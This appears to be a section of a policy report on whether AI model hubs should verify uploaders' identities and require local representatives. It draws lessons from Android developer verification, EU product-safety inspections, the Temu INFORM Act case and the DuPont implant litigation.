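Google opened verification to all Android developers in March 2026. By November, registered apps accounted for over 99% of Android installations worldwide, according to Google's figures in Pogorelec (2026), *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. In June, Forsythe had said that coverage was nearly complete on Google Play and included "a large majority" of installations from elsewhere. The remaining installations of unregistered apps therefore come mostly from outside Google Play, where independent developers publish.

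A share of installations is a poor guide to how many developers were left out, because the last 1% could include thousands of apps with a few hundred users each. The figure also measures only registration, so it doesn't show whether the apps are safe.

Google's main safety argument is that it found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those outside app stores) than on Google Play, according to *Google rolling out Android developer verification*. But Google also reviews the apps on Play and scans them for malware, so identity checks can explain only part of the difference. The first phase covers only participating stores, so Google cannot show how verification affects malware in sideloaded apps until it extends the rule to them.

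The strongest objections come from people who distribute free software. F-Droid, an independent catalogue of open-source apps, has called the programme an "existential threat", according to Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours*. Like a model hub, F-Droid offers work by volunteers who may be unwilling to register or may have moved on. The rule would also be hard to avoid, because by F-Droid's count it applies to more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

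Google has since raised the limit on its hobbyist accounts from 20 devices to 50 and published a guide for open-source catalogues. It says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes. That reasonably addresses concerns about paperwork, but not objections to giving Google one's identity at all. F-Droid's warning is still a forecast because the rule does not yet apply to most of the developers F-Droid is concerned about.

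### One case under the INFORM Consumers Act

Shortly before the INFORM Consumers Act took effect in June 2023, the FTC wrote to 50 marketplaces about their duties, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Greenberg Traurig's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement* notes that the FTC brought its first case under the act more than two years later, in September 2025.

The FTC alleged that the company behind Temu, a marketplace for cheap goods, had not shown sellers' full names and addresses everywhere that customers could shop, according to Reed Smith's *FTC enforcement action against Temu underscores importance of INFORM Consumers Act*. The company agreed to pay $2 million and to comply with the law in future, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction for Alleged Violations* (2025).

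The case concerned what Temu displayed and how customers could report suspicious sellers. It provides no evidence on whether the sellers' names were genuine, whether buyers managed to sue anyone, or whether fewer stolen goods were on sale. One settlement also does not show how well other marketplaces comply.

### Whether the EU contacts are real

Between July and December 2023, authorities from 11 European countries picked 215 online offers of goods from businesses outside the EU. They asked each business to name its responsible person in the EU, then wrote to whoever it named. Only 31 of the offers, or 14%, had a firm in the EU that accepted the role, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)63* (2025).

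The same authorities found far fewer problems in their usual checks, where no responsible person was named in 7% of cases and the wrong one was named in 5%. Neither sample was random, and the usual checks also covered goods from ordinary shops and importers, while the 2023 exercise covered only distant online sellers, the group legislators had most in mind.

In spring 2025, authorities read 1,741 online listings for childcare products, according to the European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep*. That year the trade association Toy Industries of Europe bought 70 unbranded toys from non-EU sellers on seven marketplaces and had a laboratory test them (*The online toy safety gap*, 2025). Austria's consumer health office, BAVG, contacted the representatives named for 22 cosmetics and toys and published the replies in *Schwerpunktaktion zur Kontrolle im Onlinehandel*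 (2026).

| Check | Sample | Named an EU contact | Contact confirmed the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action, 2023 | 215 online offers | 43% | 14% |
| EU sweep, spring 2025 | 1,741 listings | 68%, with full details | Not tested systematically |
| Toy makers' test, 2025 | 70 toys | 93%, in the listing | Not tested |
| Austrian inspection, published January 2026 | 22 products | 100% | 45% |

Naming a contact seems to have become common, but many of the contacts are not real. In the 2025 sweep, some authorities found that the named firm did not exist or did not know a seller had named it. In Austria, eight of the 22 representatives never replied and four denied having that role. With so few products, the true share who would confirm their role could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, so the Austrian result does not prove an improvement since 2023.

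The authorities repeated the sweep in 2026 on nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, and 42% still lacked required details, The Brussels Times reported. The products and marketplaces differed from the year before, so the two sweeps don't reliably show whether listings improved. The share of marketplaces registered with the EU's product safety portal, a simpler duty, rose from 53% to 91%.

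### Representatives for hire

A seller that needs a European address can rent one. One Polish firm advertises, on EU GPSR's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, that it will act as the responsible person from €149 a year and start within 24 hours. The offer is legal, and the firm may do its job properly, but €149 pays for a few hours of a professional's time at most and would rarely cover a laboratory test.

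The toy makers' association found that eight responsible persons represented 38 of the toys it tested, more than half the sample, and that all 38 had safety problems. Since 86% of all the toys tested had safety problems, about 33 of any 38 picked at random would have had them too. The finding shows that these representatives did not keep dangerous toys out, but it doesn't show that they were much worse than the others. The association's members also compete with the sellers it tested, and it deliberately bought unbranded goods.

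The listing for a light-up "trick thumb" with batteries that a child could easily reach included test reports that seemed to be for another product from another factory. The association points out that marketplaces do not have to check whether the responsible person has agreed to act.

Genuine representatives are more useful. In the Commission's survey, 72% of authorities said the responsible firms they contacted about a suspect product replied always or in most cases. Firms that replied cooperated in 73% of cases. These answers cover only the firms the authorities could find, and many authorities said warehouse companies in particular were hard to identify.

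### Whether goods became safer

The Commission's review of the 2021 rule on responsible persons provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Authorities reported that 12% of the products subject to the rule broke EU requirements in both 2019, before it applied, and 2022. Across all the products they checked, the rate fell from 11% to 9%. Half of the authorities surveyed had seen no change in safety or compliance that they could connect with the rule, and another 37% had no opinion.

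This suggests that the rule did little in its first year or so, but authorities choose what to inspect and may have concentrated on the riskiest goods in both years. The review's survey also received only one response from a warehouse company and none from authorised representatives.

Tests of toys do not point to a large improvement either. CASP's *Toys from non-EU webshops*, from a 2021 EU testing programme, reports that 88% of the toys for children under three and 80% of the others failed requirements. Four years later, 96% of the toys in the industry's test failed, but the industry chose different toys, so the rise may not show that toys became less safe. In Latvia, the Consumer Rights Protection Centre's *Online platforms often lack essential information* reports that 56% of 130 products from third-country platforms were unsafe. None of these tests includes a comparison group of goods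 that the rules did not cover.

The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products* (2026) reports a 35% rise in measures such as recalls and border stops, and calls this a sign that the Commission's alert system was becoming more effective. The rise could equally mean that more dangerous goods were arriving. To tell these explanations apart, the authorities would have to test a random sample of the same kinds of product every year.

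### Action against the marketplaces

Marketplaces mostly comply when an authority writes to them about a particular listing. During the 2025 sweep, authorities sent 252 orders and received a response to 200. But at least ten listings or products reappeared after removal, and authorities found 16 listings for products that the EU had already flagged as dangerous. The toy makers also found unsafe products still on sale when they bought ten toys that looked identical to ones that had failed their tests a year earlier, some from the same seller as before. All ten failed again.

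The Commission has also questioned how the largest marketplaces work as a whole. In 2025 it made AliExpress's promises to improve seller tracing legally binding, and preliminarily found that both AliExpress and Temu had done too little about the risk of illegal goods. These cases concern the companies' systems and do not measure injuries. By September 2026 the Commission was considering a major overhaul of import rules, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), so it evidently did not think existing rules had solved the problem.

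In the United States, Amazon began in September 2021 to pay customers' claims of up to $1,000 for injury or damage from defective products, including those of outside sellers. It said it might pay larger claims if the seller did not respond. It also required sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry liability insurance. These changes came soon after the California rulings and the safety commission's complaint, so the threat of liability probably played a part, though Amazon may also have wanted happier customers. The scheme shows that a platform can compensate victims of unreachable sellers when it has the sellers' payments and insurance details, but it does not show whether the products became safer.

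### A supplier that stood in for a bankrupt manufacturer

The best evidence of how liability affects suppliers comes from medicine. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. It then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did other suppliers. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers from most such claims.

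In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own research on these materials did not change significantly. The lawsuits hurt implant makers because they could no longer get the materials they needed.

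Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, and some of the abandoned implants might have been as bad as Vitek's. The study also cannot put a value on the injuries that greater caution prevented. But DuPont was in much the same position as a free hub. It supplied a general-purpose material, earned almost nothing from this use of it, and could not control what the manufacturer did. It decided the business was not worth the risk even though it had not lost in court.

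### What carries over to model hubs

Apple could get developers to fill in its form because those who sold apps would lose income if their apps disappeared from the EU store. Someone who uploaded a free model two years ago loses nothing by ignoring a hub's e-mail, so a hub should expect a larger share of its uploaders to drop out than Apple saw, even if its form takes only ten minutes. Aggregators are in a position closer to Apple's, since most of the companies behind their models want customers.

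The Android figures suggest that a hub could verify the makers of its most popular models quite easily. Hugging Face downloads are also concentrated, so verifying a few thousand accounts would probably cover most downloads. This would help in Case B, where a widely used model comes from a company that wants to be known. It would help much less in Case A, because undressing tools and models of particular people have small audiences and their makers would be verified last.

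The clearest lesson from the EU inspections is that a hub should contact the representative before it lists a model. When nobody checked, sellers named firms that did not exist or had never heard of the sellers. A health regulator using such contacts would waste its time, as the Austrian office did with half of its letters. Contacting every named firm is more practical for models than for goods, because far fewer foreign companies publish popular models than sell toys and phone chargers.

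Acceptance alone would not make a representative careful, however. If the law requires only an address, developers will buy the cheapest one. The €149 service exists because representatives have few duties and face little risk, and AI developers would soon find similar offers. Representatives for goods may have to pay for injuries under the new product liability law, and it should then become clear whether they raise their prices or turn sellers away.

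Checks before the first listing matter more for a hub than for a marketplace, because customs officers can stop the next batch of a dangerous toy, whereas a dangerous model has to get through only once. These checks are also harder for a hub. Ordinary laboratory tests would have revealed every fault that the toy makers found, but a hub has no equivalent test for a general language model.

Compliance seems to vary with platform size. In the 2025 sweep, 81% of listings on the five largest marketplaces gave full details of the responsible person, compared with 38% on the smaller ones. A similar rule might therefore work well at Hugging Face and badly at small hubs, which could attract the uploaders that Hugging Face had refused. But the smaller marketplaces responded to 88% of the authorities' orders, compared with 74% for the largest. A small hub may fail to check every uploader in advance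 but still act when a regulator writes to it. Size may not be the cause of either difference, because the authorities did not choose the marketplaces at random and large and small marketplaces have different sellers.

### The cost to small developers and open research

The measured costs of these rules are mostly low. About two-thirds of the authorities the Commission surveyed reported no change in their own costs, and a few manufacturers estimated that the responsible-person rule costs them 1% to 1.5% of what they spend on complying with EU law. Universities and companies already have a registered name and a public address, so an identity check would hardly inconvenience them.

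But surveys of manufacturers leave out people who gave up. The small developers who objected to Apple's rule were worried about strangers knowing where they lived, a problem that financial accounts don't record. A hub could avoid it by keeping volunteers' addresses private. Some researchers also need temporary anonymity because many AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so they share models through unnamed accounts until the review is over. They could still do this if the hub checked their identities privately.

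At the advertised price, a laboratory that needed a representative in each of ten countries would pay about €1,500 a year in total for firms that did almost nothing. Representatives who had to pay for injuries would charge far more, and a laboratory that could not afford them might stop publishing weights, much as the implant suppliers withdrew their materials.

Exempting everyone who publishes for free would avoid these burdens, but it would also exempt the uploader in Case A and, in many cases, the company in Case B. The evidence from apps and goods supports something in between. Private identity checks seem light enough to ask of most people who publish to a wide audience. Requiring a local representative with real duties is a much heavier demand, easier to justify for a company that earns money from its models than for a research group that does not.
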